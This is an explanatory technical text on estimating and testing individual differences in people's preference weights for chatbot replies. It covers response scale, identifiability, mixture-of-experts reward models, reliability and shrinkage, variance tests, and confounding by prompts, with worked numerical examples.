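Researchers can also compare weights on features fixed in advance, such as the four written ones in Katz and colleagues' study. A researcher who has already trained a model with learned features can still do this by scoring the same replies with each person's reward model and fitting those scores to written features such as word count. The resulting weights have a definite meaning, but they can also reflect qualities that the written features leave out. For example, if detail is not among the features and longer replies tend to be more detailed, a person who likes detail will appear to like length.

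### Taste and response scale

Fixing the features leaves another ambiguity. Two people can want the same things and differ only in how consistently they choose them. The response scale s describes this consistency, and it multiplies all of a person's weights:

P(the person chooses A) = σ(s × α · d),

where α stands for their tastes and d for the feature differences. The answers reveal only the product s × α. If Ana's response scale halves, her fitted weights drop from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), and her probability of choosing the shorter reply in the (1, 0) query drops from 0.82 to 0.68. Her trade-offs are the same. She would still accept a reply three units less warm to make it one unit shorter, because the ratio of her weights is still 3.

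Researchers who study consumer and travel choices have long argued about this problem. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, attribute differences in scale to factors outside the model. Even a careful respondent will have comparatively small weights on the included features if outside factors strongly affect their choices.

Suppose Ana also cares about humour, but the model has no feature for it. If humour varies independently of shortness and warmth, and its contribution to the difference in reward between two options has a standard deviation of about 2.8, her fitted weights on shortness and warmth will be about half their true size. Her choices will look inconsistent because she is responding to something the researcher didn't measure.

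Fiebig and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed estimating scale and taste together. In the simplest version of their model, each person's weights are their individual tastes multiplied by their scale. On all ten datasets they tested, models that allowed scale to vary scored better than the usual model of varying tastes on two standard criteria that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. They add that such models can describe both people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people whose choices look nearly random.

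Hess and Train accept that such models can fit well but reject the conclusion that they isolate scale. When scale varies across people, all of a person's weights are larger or smaller together, so weights on different features become correlated. Tastes can produce the same pattern. For example, consumers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to attractive financing. K features have K(K − 1)/2 correlations between their weights, or 28 for eight features. Most versions of the Fiebig model replace all of these with a single scale parameter, which captures correlation from any source.

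The same problem would arise with chatbot users. If people with large weights on shortness also tend to have large weights on warmth, the reason may be that some people answer more consistently than others, or that people who care about style care about both aspects of it. The fitted weights would look the same in either case. Hess and Train recommend allowing all the correlations without trying to divide them into scale and taste. Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed Logit* (2025), a set of teaching slides, gives the same warning.

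*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models, is similarly cautious. It fits a scale but does not assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because people may also disagree when a task is unclear or when their preferences legitimately differ. It also finds that variation in reply length can affect the fitted scale even when the strength of preference is unchanged.

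Restricting the weights can also make a difference in scale look like a difference in taste. LoRe requires each person's weights to sum to one, so it can't represent inconsistent choices by shrinking all of that person's weights. It may instead fit a different mixture of basis rewards for them.

The table shows what survives a change of features and a change in one person's response scale.

| Quantity | Features and weights changed by A | One person's scale halved |
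|---|---|---|
| Individual weights | Change | Change |
| Ratio of two weights | Changes | Same |
| Choice probabilities on common pairs | Same | Change |
| Which option each person usually prefers | Same | Same |
| Similarity of reward differences on common pairs | Same | Same |

Ana's ratio of 3 becomes 5 after multiplying by A, so ratios are useful only when the features are fixed. They also become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. The last two rows are the safest comparisons. But if a researcher wants to know how reliably two people will choose a particular reply, their choice probabilities are the right comparison, whatever combination of taste and scale produces them.

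### What binary choices can identify

These comparisons require the researcher to know who gave each answer. Without this, even an unlimited number of binary choices can leave the variation in people's weights undetermined. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for the case where each person answers one comparison.

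Their proof uses a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −β. For any pair of options,

½σ(β · d) + ½σ(−β · d) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Every comparison splits evenly, whatever β is. If half the population has Ana's weights and half has the opposite ones, the data look exactly like data from people who are indifferent to everything.

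Asking people to choose among three options can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a short, a medium and a long reply differ only in length, in steps of one unit. Someone with Ana's weights chooses the short reply 79% of the time, the medium one 18% and the long one 4%. Someone with the opposite weights chooses the long reply 79% of the time and the short one 4%.

| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
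|---|---|---|---|
| Half like Ana, half opposite | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A vote between any two of these replies would still split evenly in both populations, but the low share for the medium reply shows which population is divided.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a general result from earlier work in econometrics, which is that one choice among at least three options from each of infinitely many people determines the whole distribution of weights. The result assumes that the features are known, that rewards are weighted sums of them, and that choices follow the standard formula for several options. The options must also vary enough in every feature, people's weights must be unrelated to which options they see, and extreme weights must be rare enough. If the features are learned, the freedom to choose A returns. The result also doesn't overcome Hess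 and Train's objection, because the fitted weights whose distribution it determines already combine taste with response scale.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied binary answers from one person identify that person's weights. Since the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals w · d, each pair gives one linear equation. If Ana chooses A with probability 0.82 on the (1, 0) query and 0.62 on (0, 1), her weights are about 1.5 and 0.5. With K known features, the researcher needs at least K pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent, and enough answers to estimate the probabilities. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical because they expect realistic reward models to have a very large number of features. The objection is weaker for methods such as PReF, which learn only a few shared features.

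One experiment compared choices between two phrases with choices between three, using simulated users with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each user answered only one question, and an expectation-maximisation method trained a language model for each type it found. For the opposite types, accuracy was 52% and 55% with two options and 58% for both with three, an improvement the theory predicts. For the remaining type, accuracy was 65% with two options and 63% with three. Even with three options, these models were much less accurate than models trained on each type's own data, which scored 71% to 77%.

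Repeated answers from the same person can also reveal variation without any features. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare how often two people disagree on a query with how often one person disagrees with themselves when asked twice. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, then

disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 × Var(p),

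where Var(p) is the variance of p across the population. In an equal mix of people like Ana and Ben, two randomly chosen people give different answers to the (1, 0) query 48% of the time, and one person gives different answers on two occasions 38% of the time. If everyone instead chose A with probability 0.60, both figures would be 48%. The gap of about 10 points therefore comes entirely from lasting differences between people.

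The calculation assumes that only a person's tastes link their first and second answers. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more decided than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend letting people decline to choose, because a forced choice can hide a lack of preference. The researchers tested their methods only on artificial data.

Repeated queries can also help explain a low fitted scale. With half-size weights, Ana chooses the shorter reply in the (1, 0) query 68% of the time, so two answers to the same query should agree 56% of the time. If her answers agree much more often than that, the model is probably missing a feature she cares about, such as humour.

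### Whether a learned component means anything

Comparable weights would still be hard to interpret if the components they apply to had no clear meaning. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, examined this question in mixture-of-experts reward models. In these models, several experts score each reply, and a network called a router decides how much each expert counts for a given prompt. The reward is

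r(x, y) = Σ π_k(x) r_k(x, y),

where r_k is expert k's score and π_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are positive and sum to one. Wang and colleagues kept the model's design and training data fixed and changed only the training loss, adding three penalties, or regularisers:

- Local sparsity penalises spreading the weight for a single prompt over many experts.
- Global balance penalises using the same few experts for all prompts.
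- Expert diversity penalises correlation between the experts' reward differences, so that the experts do not become copies of one another.

The penalties work together. In single training runs, the model sent every prompt to one expert when it had the sparsity penalty but no balance penalty. With both of these but no diversity penalty, it used all the experts, but their reward differences had a correlation of about 0.78.

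Wang and colleagues then apply three tests. For coherence, they check whether the prompts where the model relies most on an expert have something in common. For correspondence, they check whether the expert is better on those prompts and whether changing its weight has the expected effect. For composability, they check whether new weights on the same experts can represent preferences that the model was not trained on.

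The first test of coherence used Reddit posts from four categories, including cooking and fiction, without giving the model the category labels. An expert's "purity" is the share of its 50 most strongly routed test posts that belong to its main category. The table shows averages over three runs with five experts.

| | Ordinary model | With the three penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 100% |
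| Purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Expert's advantage on its own category | −0.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Correlation between experts | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 70.2% |

Purity is weak evidence by itself, because it counts only the posts that each expert ranks highest. In one setting, the model sent nearly every post to the same expert and still reached a purity of 92%. Purity also varied between settings and runs. Stronger sparsity and balance penalties reduced it to 54.8%, and an ordinary model reached 74.4% in one run. An expert's advantage on its own category is better evidence, because it shows that the experts score replies differently in a useful way.

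Changing the weights directly gives a stronger test. Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on comparisons in which the better reply depended on a stated criterion, such as clarity or creativity. At test time they removed the criterion from the prompt and raised the weight of the expert most associated with it. With all the weight on that expert, over 60% of the previously wrong choices became correct. Averaged over several weights, the rate was 4.2 points higher than for the best alternative model. Raising the weight of a random expert also changed many choices, so the match between expert and criterion explains only part of the effect.

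To test composability, they trained 20 experts on a large collection of preference data, froze them, and adjusted only the router using 50 examples of a new criterion. They did this for seven criteria, including humour and scientific rigour. The table gives the average accuracy after adaptation, with the gain in brackets. It also includes their tests with another starting model, other training data and simulated users.

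| Test | Ordinary model | With the three penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Seven criteria, main experiment | 53.5% (+9.6) | 72.1% (+25.8) |
| Seven criteria, larger starting model | 65.9% (+21.5) | 80.2% (+36.1) |
| Seven criteria, trained on LM Arena data | 78.7% (+16.4) | 79.2% (+21.8) |
| Five simulated users from PersonalLLM | 92.7% (−0.7) | 94.1% (+2.5) |

In the main experiment, the penalties lowered accuracy on ordinary preferences by about one point, from 84.8% to 83.8%, but led to a much larger gain after adaptation. This advantage depends on the training data. On LM Arena data, the adapted models differed by only half a point, because the ordinary model was more accurate before adaptation.

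These results show that training can produce distinct, reusable experts, but not that the experts correspond to differences between people. The router takes only the prompt as input, so the experts specialise in kinds of request. Wang and colleagues describe experts for competition mathematics, requests for computer code and requests for personal advice, among others, but these descriptions don't specify what each expert rewards in a reply. When the researchers adapted the router to prefer innovative replies, the expert whose weight rose most was the one for questions with factual errors or absurd premises. Similarly, a rise in Ana's weight on the mathematics expert wouldn't show that she likes mathematics.

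The criteria for adaptation are also written instructions rather than people's tastes. The PersonalLLM test is closer to personalisation, but its five users are weighted averages of reward models, as in LoRe's test. On these users, the model with penalties started about two points behind the ordinary one and finished 1.4 points ahead. A single reward model without adaptation scored 92.4%, so personalisation could improve the predictions only a little.

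## Testing whether weights differ by more than sampling error

Fixing the features and their units makes two people's weights comparable, but the estimated weights still contain sampling error. Suppose 100 people all have a true weight of 0.5 on shortness. Each answers 20 comparison queries in which the replies differ only in that one is a unit shorter, so each person picks the shorter reply with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

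The standard error of a weight fitted to n such answers is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). For 20 answers it is 0.46, almost as large as the true weight. About nine of the 100 people will choose the longer reply more often and get a negative weight. About four of the 100 will get weights of −0.41 or lower, and about three will get 1.73 or higher. Judging by the fitted weights alone, some people seem to love short replies and others seem to dislike them, even though all 100 have the same true weight.

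Psychologists also have to separate real differences between people from sampling error. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word is printed, and they usually respond faster when the word names that colour, by around 50 milliseconds on average. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, calculate that 100 trials per condition leave a standard error of about 28 milliseconds on each person's difference, so a few people will appear to have a reversed effect by chance. In one dataset nine people did, but after Rouder and Haaf separated the noise from the true variation, it seemed likely that everyone had the usual effect.

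### Spread, reliability and shrinkage

They separated the two with a hierarchical model, which describes individuals and the population together. For choices between replies that differ in one feature, it is

P(person a chooses A) = σ(w_a × d), where w_a ~ Normal(μ, τ²).

Here d is the feature difference, μ is the average weight, and τ is the standard deviation of true weights across users. Statisticians call w_a a random slope. We estimate μ and τ by fitting the model to all users' answers.

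Fitted weights vary because people differ and because each weight has a sampling error, so

variance of fitted weights = τ² + s²,

where s is the standard error. The identical people's fitted weights have a standard deviation of about 0.46, which sampling error fully explains. If the standard deviation were 0.62 instead, the estimated spread would be √(0.62² − 0.46²) = 0.42.

Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

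reliability = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The table shows the reliability for two spreads that *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) estimated for real annotators. It assumes an average weight of 0.5 and replies that differ by one unit. Datasets scale their features differently, so the figures are only illustrative.

| Answers per person | Standard error | Reliability if τ = 0.42 | Reliability if τ = 0.22 |
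|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 67 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 97 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 352 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the median participant answered 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. If all the comparisons were like the example's queries, PRISM's 19 would measure even the more variable feature with a reliability of only 0.44.

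Low reliability also makes correlations between weights look weaker than they are. If people's true weights on shortness and warmth correlated at 0.6, and the researcher measured both with a reliability of 0.45, the fitted weights would correlate at only about 0.27. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, found that trial noise was about eight times greater than individual variability in 24 psychological tasks. They add that the standard correction for this weakening is unstable with this much noise.

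Reliability also depends on who takes part. *Qualitative Individual Differences are Useful, but Reliability Should be Assessed* describes it as a property of scores from a particular population rather than of a task. In a group with half the spread (0.21), 20 answers would give a reliability of 0.17 instead of 0.45. Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, therefore recommend simulating the planned study instead of relying on a rule such as 100 trials per condition.

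Shrinkage uses the reliability to correct each person's weight:

shrunken weight = μ + reliability × (fitted weight − μ).

Someone who picked the shorter reply 8 times out of 20 has a fitted weight of −0.41. With a spread of 0.42, the reliability is 0.45 and the shrunken weight is 0.5 + 0.45 × (−0.91) = 0.09. This person probably likes short replies slightly, but there is a 39% chance that their true weight is negative. If the spread is zero, the reliability is zero and everybody gets the average weight of 0.5.

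Shrinkage improves the estimate for each person but makes the group look too uniform. With a spread of 0.42, about 12% of people truly prefer longer replies. Counting negative fitted weights gives about 21%, and counting negative shrunken weights gives about 4%. The share should instead be calculated from the estimated distribution of true weights, with mean μ and standard deviation τ.

### Testing whether the spread is zero

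An estimated spread above zero can still be due to chance. A likelihood ratio test compares how well the hierarchical model fits the data with and without a spread:

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood with the best τ − log-likelihood with τ = 0).

For each value of τ, the likelihood averages over all the weights a person could have. A large LR means the answers are much more probable if people's weights differ than if everyone has the same weights.

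When people are identical, LR doesn't follow the usual chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, because τ is a spread and τ = 0 is its smallest possible value. About half the time, their fitted weights will vary less than expected from sampling error, and the best estimate of τ and LR will both be zero. *Likelihood ratio test for variance components in nonlinear mixed effects models* (Baey, Cournède and Kuhn, 2017) describes the resulting distribution, which is half a spike at zero and half the usual chi-square.

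When testing only one spread, the researcher can halve the ordinary p-value. An LR of 3.0 has an ordinary p-value of 0.083 and a corrected p-value of 0.042. The 5% significance threshold for the LR falls from 3.84 to 2.71.

Halving the p-value is wrong in more complicated models. Suppose the model already lets weights on warmth vary between users, and the researcher tests whether weights on shortness vary too, allowing the two weights to be correlated. Baey and colleagues' result then gives a mixture of chi-square distributions with one and two degrees of freedom. For an LR of 4.0, the correct p-value lies between 0.046 and 0.135, but halving would give 0.023. Even for a single spread, the half-and-half mixture can be inaccurate, according to *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022).

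The test also assumes that people's weights follow a normal distribution and that their answers are independent given those weights. Independence is doubtful for chatbot data, because one conversation can contain several related answers. If a person's 20 answers were only as informative as 10 independent ones, the weights of identical people would appear to have a spread of 0.46. Differences in response scale also produce a real spread in the weights, even among people with the same tastes.

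A test can give a significant result even when the individual weights are inaccurate. If 100 people whose weights have a spread of 0.42 answer 20 queries each, a test for extra variation will detect it about 99% of the time, although the reliability of the individual weights is only 0.45. This happens because the test combines evidence from all 100 people, while each person's estimated weight depends mostly on their own 20 answers.

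### Shuffling who gave each answer

A permutation test avoids the chi-square approximation. It keeps all the answers but shuffles the names attached to them:

1. Estimate the spread from the real data.
2. Shuffle the names, leaving each person with the same number of answers as before.
3. Estimate the spread again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.

The p-value is (1 + k) / 1,000, where k is the number of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the real one. If k is 19, the p-value is 0.02. *Permutation-based variance component test in generalized linear mixed model* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) developed a permutation version of the likelihood ratio test for logistic models, whose likelihood can't be computed exactly.

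The shuffle has to split up each person's answers. If a researcher only swaps Ana's whole set of answers with Ben's, the model learns the same weights under different names. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about swapping users during training.

The test assumes that, if nobody differs, any person could equally well have given any of the answers the shuffle might assign them. This assumption fails if people saw different comparisons and the researcher shuffles names across all of them, so the researcher should shuffle names only among people who judged the same comparison. Comparisons that only one person judged then contribute nothing to the test, which rules out using it on PRISM, where each prompt has a single annotator. If answers within a conversation are related, the shuffle should also move them together.

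Shuffling can also show whether a striking pattern is due to noise. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much a language model's accuracy at sorting news articles depended on having the right user's history instead of a random user's. In one model, the tenth of users with the largest effects accounted for 51% of the total, but noise would produce almost exactly this much concentration even if the history mattered equally for everyone. The Gini coefficient, which measures concentration, was 0.761, compared with 0.758 in permuted data in which everyone had the same true effect.

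The standard deviation of the effects was 0.323, higher than its permuted value of 0.294. If the permuted value measures only noise, noise accounts for about 83% of the variance between users.

### Comparing two halves of each person's answers

Split-half reliability tests whether people who get a high weight from one half of their answers also get a high weight from the other half. The researcher fits a weight to each half and calculates the correlation between the two weights across people. If everyone has the same true weight, the expected correlation is zero.

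Each half has fewer answers than the full set, so the correlation r understates the reliability of the full weights. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects this:

reliability with all answers = 2r / (1 + r).

With a spread of 0.42 and 20 answers per person, the expected correlation between halves is 0.29. The formula gives 2 × 0.29 / 1.29 = 0.45, which matches the table above.

This method doesn't require weights to follow a normal distribution, but it needs many people. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.29 has a margin of error of about 0.18. With the 28 volunteers in Shenfeld and colleagues' study, the margin would be about 0.35, so the test could easily miss real differences.

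The two halves must be equally informative and have unrelated errors. If answers from one conversation fall into both halves, whatever made that conversation unusual will push both weights in the same direction. Keeping each conversation within one half avoids this. Even then, both halves may come from the same afternoon, so a high correlation doesn't show that the person would answer the same way a month later.

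### Predicting one person's choices with another's weights

Researchers can also swap people's weights and check whether Ana's weights predict her held-out choices better than Ben's do. If their preferences are identical, neither set of weights should do better on average. The held-out choices need to be independent of the choices used to fit the weights, so the two groups of choices should come from different conversations.

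Ana's estimated weights may predict her choices better than Ben's weights do, but still worse than the population's average weights. The table shows the expected squared error in a person's weight when τ = 0.42 and everyone has answered 20 queries. Smaller errors lead to better predictions.

| Weight used to predict a person's choices | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Their own, with shrinkage | 0.10 |
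| Population average | 0.18 |
| Their own, without shrinkage | 0.21 |
| Another person's, with shrinkage | 0.26 |
| Another person's, without shrinkage | 0.57 |

Without shrinkage, replacing a person's weight with someone else's more than doubles the error, so a swap test would indicate strong personal differences. But the average weight has a smaller error than the person's own weight. An unshrunken personal weight has a smaller expected error than the average only when its reliability is above 0.5.

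Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in recommendation systems, though for a different reason. They tested six methods that give each user personal weights on the images, sound and text of recommended items. No method beat a single shared set of weights on every dataset and measure. On one dataset of short videos, one method was 0.69 percentage points less accurate than the shared weights, yet swapping its weights between users lowered its accuracy by another 4.64 points.

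That method calculated the weights from the same user embedding it used to predict which videos the person liked. When the researchers gave the weights a separate embedding, the swap had almost no effect. They conclude that personal weights should beat both another user's weights and the best shared ones. To check that the audit could detect real differences, they planted artificial preferences of four strengths in the data. The audit detected even the weakest, and stronger preferences produced larger effects.

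In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, too, most of the swap effect came from another user's history lowering accuracy. Accuracy was 10.1 points higher with the user's own history than with a random user's. A model trained without any history was 2.3 points less accurate than one with the user's own history, and 7.9 points more accurate than one with a random user's.

### Testing many features

A reward model may have dozens of features, and each additional test raises the chance of a false positive. If users' weights don't differ on any of 31 features and the tests are independent, there is an 80% chance that the spread in weights will be significant at the 5% level for at least one feature.

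The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature would need a p-value below 0.05/31 = 0.0016. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Zheng and colleagues used, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at most 0.0016 times its rank. That feature and all those with smaller p-values count as significant. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the significant results will be false positives on average.

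The number of tests grows even faster when individuals are compared with each other. With 20 answers each, two people's estimated weights must differ by about 1.3 to be significant at the 5% level. Ana's and Ben's weights on shortness differ by 2.0, so the test would detect the difference about three-quarters of the time. But 100 people form 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of those pairs would differ significantly even if everyone had the same weights. A significant difference between the two most different people is therefore weak evidence that anyone's weights really differ.

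A related problem arises when a researcher picks the feature with the largest estimated spread, because that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. To avoid this, the researcher can use half of the people to pick the feature and the other half to estimate its spread.

### People who judged different prompts

Users with the same tastes can get different weights because they ask for different things, and more data won't fix this. Suppose everyone has a weight of 1.5 on shortness for factual questions and −0.5 for stories, where they prefer longer replies. Eva asks factual questions 90% of the time, and Finn asks for stories 90% of the time. Fitting one weight per person gives 1.23 for Eva and −0.32 for Finn.

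Unless the researcher compares people on the same prompts, this would pass all the tests above as a true difference. The likelihood ratio would be large, the two halves of each person's answers would agree, and Eva's weight would predict her held-out choices better than Finn's would.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as confounding, meaning that something about the user affects both the prompt and the choice. For example, medical experts ask more technical questions and may also prefer more technical replies. They simulated raters who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's goal. When the two always matched in training, accuracy was high on matching prompts but below 55% when one group received the other group's type of prompt. Accuracy improved as the training data included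 more of these mismatched prompts.

The best solution is to assign prompts at random or show everyone the same pairs. Community Alignment includes shared prompts only for the first turn of a conversation, because annotators wrote the later prompts themselves.

If the users have no pairs in common, the researcher can match pairs by type of prompt and feature differences, or fit a separate weight for each type of prompt. Given enough answers, Eva and Finn would then both get weights close to 1.5 for factual questions and −0.5 for stories. But only two of Eva's 20 answers would be about stories, far too few to estimate her weight for them.

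The closeness of the match matters. Romanova and colleagues replaced each user's history with increasingly similar ones.

| Replacement for the user's own history | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random user's | 10.1 points |
| Similar user's | 3.6 points |
| Mixture of other users' articles, matched by category and content | 0.9 points |

Histories reduced to a list of article categories reproduced 86% of the original gap, so much of it came from the subject matter. In a separate test on users absent from training, a person's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing a user's records with another user's on similar content.

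Matching can also remove some of the differences in taste that the researcher wants to measure, because people with similar histories may have similar tastes. A small gap between well-matched people therefore doesn't prove that tastes are the same across the population.

### Paragraphs and lists in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues applied a hierarchical model to real people's choices between chatbot replies. Their method, called WIMHF after the paper's title, first learns features from the replies without using the choices.

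They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one reply's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, is then trained to reconstruct this difference from 32 numbers, called features, about four of which are nonzero for a typical pair. A feature is positive when the first reply has more of some quality and negative when the second does.

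GPT-5 describes each feature after seeing five pairs for which the feature has large values. To check the description, a smaller model uses it to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. On Community Alignment, a language model judged whether any of a pair's four active features matched the annotator's written reason for their choice. At least one matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

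This approach has an advantage over RFM and PReF for comparing people because its features come only from the replies and stay fixed while the researchers fit the annotators' weights, so they can't adapt to the quirks of individual annotators. However, the features predicted choices on Community Alignment less accurately than a fine-tuned reward model, with an AUC of 0.687 compared with 0.769.

For each feature, Movva and colleagues first fit a separate logistic regression for each annotator, controlling for the difference in length, to get a weight and its standard error. They then use these results to estimate the average weight and the spread across annotators. The table shows five features with large spreads and one with a small spread. The last column gives the share of the fitted normal distribution that has the opposite sign from the average.

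| Feature | Average weight | Spread τ | Opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or philosophical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
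| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Paragraphs were the least popular feature on average but also the one on which annotators differed most. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer them to lists, close to the 19% in the table, which is calculated from the rounded average and spread. The share alone is misleading. In the last row, for example, annotators' weights on outdoor activities often have opposite signs, but nearly all are close to zero.

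The 18% also depends on the assumption that people's weights follow a normal curve, which always puts some people on each side of zero. Rouder and Haaf propose testing directly whether people's true weights differ in sign, by comparing the ordinary model with one in which all the weights have the same sign and another in which they are all equal. Movva and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it's less certain that some people truly prefer paragraphs than that people differ in how much they prefer lists.

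The robustness checks cover 31 features and only annotators with at least 200 annotations, about three times the median number per annotator. Two methods of estimating the spread gave almost identical rankings of the features, with a rank correlation of 0.97. When the researchers split the annotators into two random groups, the rankings from the two groups had a correlation of 0.77 under either method.

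The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual annotators. But the check splits people into two groups rather than splitting each person's answers, so it doesn't measure how reliable any one person's weights are. It also doesn't test whether a spread is above zero. If related answers inflate the spread of the same features in both groups, the two rankings will still agree. The paper reports no likelihood ratio test for zero spread and no test with shuffled annotator identities.

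Related answers are unlikely to explain all of the 0.42 spread for paragraphs. In the example at the start of this section, if 200 answers carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, identical people would appear to have a spread of about 0.15. That is far below the spread for paragraphs but about twice the spread for outdoor activities.

Differences in prompts are a more serious concern, because annotators wrote many of their own prompts and the features ignore the prompt. The measured preference for prose could vary between annotators partly because some ask for letters and others for travel plans. The weight on sustainability shows how much prompts can matter. Mentioning sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded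 that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Repeating the analysis on the shared opening prompts would show how much of the variation in each weight between annotators comes from prompts.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether weights differ between demographic groups, using a likelihood ratio test with a Bonferroni correction. The weight on paragraphs varied with age, gender and education, and the weight on sustainability varied with country and politics. But the regressions have no separate weights for individual annotators, so they treat 100 answers from one person as if they came from 100 people. In the example model, with a spread of 0.42 and 100 answers per person, this would make the standard error of a group difference about 2.3 times too small. Some of the reported p-values are extremely low, but the weaker results might not remain significant after correcting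 for this.

The researchers then tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They fitted shared weights to the half of the annotators with the fewest annotations. For each remaining annotator, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. The adjustment included shrinkage, which kept the weight close to the shared one for people with few answers.

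The improvement in AUC on held-out conversations was statistically significant and grew with the number of conversations, reaching 1.1% at 16. The comparison was with shared weights, so it meets the stricter of Zheng and colleagues' two conditions. However, the shared weights came from less active annotators. If active annotators differ from less active ones as a group, a single new weight for all active annotators could have produced part of the gain. Swapping weights between active annotators would test this.

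When there were only a few conversations, choosing those with the largest values of the paragraph feature produced bigger gains than choosing at random. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this. For someone with a weight of 0.5, a pair that differs by two units is about 3.3 times as informative as one that differs by one.

Movva and colleagues argue for personalising only low-risk features such as formatting. Adapting a chatbot to someone's political or moral preferences could create an echo chamber, while giving them paragraphs instead of lists could do little harm. The features have readable descriptions, so a developer can choose which ones to personalise. A fully personalised reward model might predict choices better, but it would be harder to see which preferences it had learned. Community Alignment also has too few answers per person to estimate many personal weights reliably, which is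 another reason to limit their number.

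## Whether a person's answers express a stable preference

The tests in the previous section detect regular differences between people's answers, but those differences may not reflect what people want. Suppose a researcher asks Ana and Ben which of two replies is more helpful. Ana takes "helpful" to mean quick to use and Ben takes it to mean comforting, but both would prefer to receive the same replies. Their fitted weights will differ, and the difference will pass the tests. Personal reward models would then favor different replies for each of them, even though they want the same ones. A habit of clicking the left-hand reply can also look like a preference for short replies if the shorter reply is on the left more often.

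People with no view at all answer more or less at random, so their fitted weights come out close to zero. Shrinkage then gives them some of the population's average taste, which they don't have.

### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and different readings

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey questions at different times had low correlations, as if many people had answered at random. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey greatly changes the distribution of answers.

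A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this in 1995. People sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher, and they choose differently when a "90% survival rate" is described as a "10% mortality rate". Their answers partly reflect what they care about, but might have changed with different wording.

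Measurement non-invariance means that a question measures different things in different people, as "helpful" does for Ana and Ben. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend different checks for these problems.

| Check | What the researcher varies | What a failure mainly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The occasion | A non-attitude |
| Rewording | The wording, keeping the meaning | A constructed preference |
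| Swapped order | Which option comes first | Answering with little effort |
| Several items on one value | The example, keeping the value at stake | Different readings of the question, if the researcher compares people |

Each check corresponds only roughly to one cause. Someone with no opinion will also fail the rewording check, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that sorting answers into these categories takes judgement.

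Ana and Ben each apply their own meaning of "helpful" consistently, so they would pass every check that looks at one person at a time. A researcher has to compare people to find the problem. Differential item functioning analysis looks for items that people answer differently even though they answer the other items alike. Interviews about how people understood the question can also help. For comparison queries, the researcher could also ask Ana and Ben which reply is quicker to use, which is more comforting and which they would rather receive. If they agree on all three but disagree on which is more helpful, they differ only about the word, and the researcher should fix the question instead of personalising the reward.

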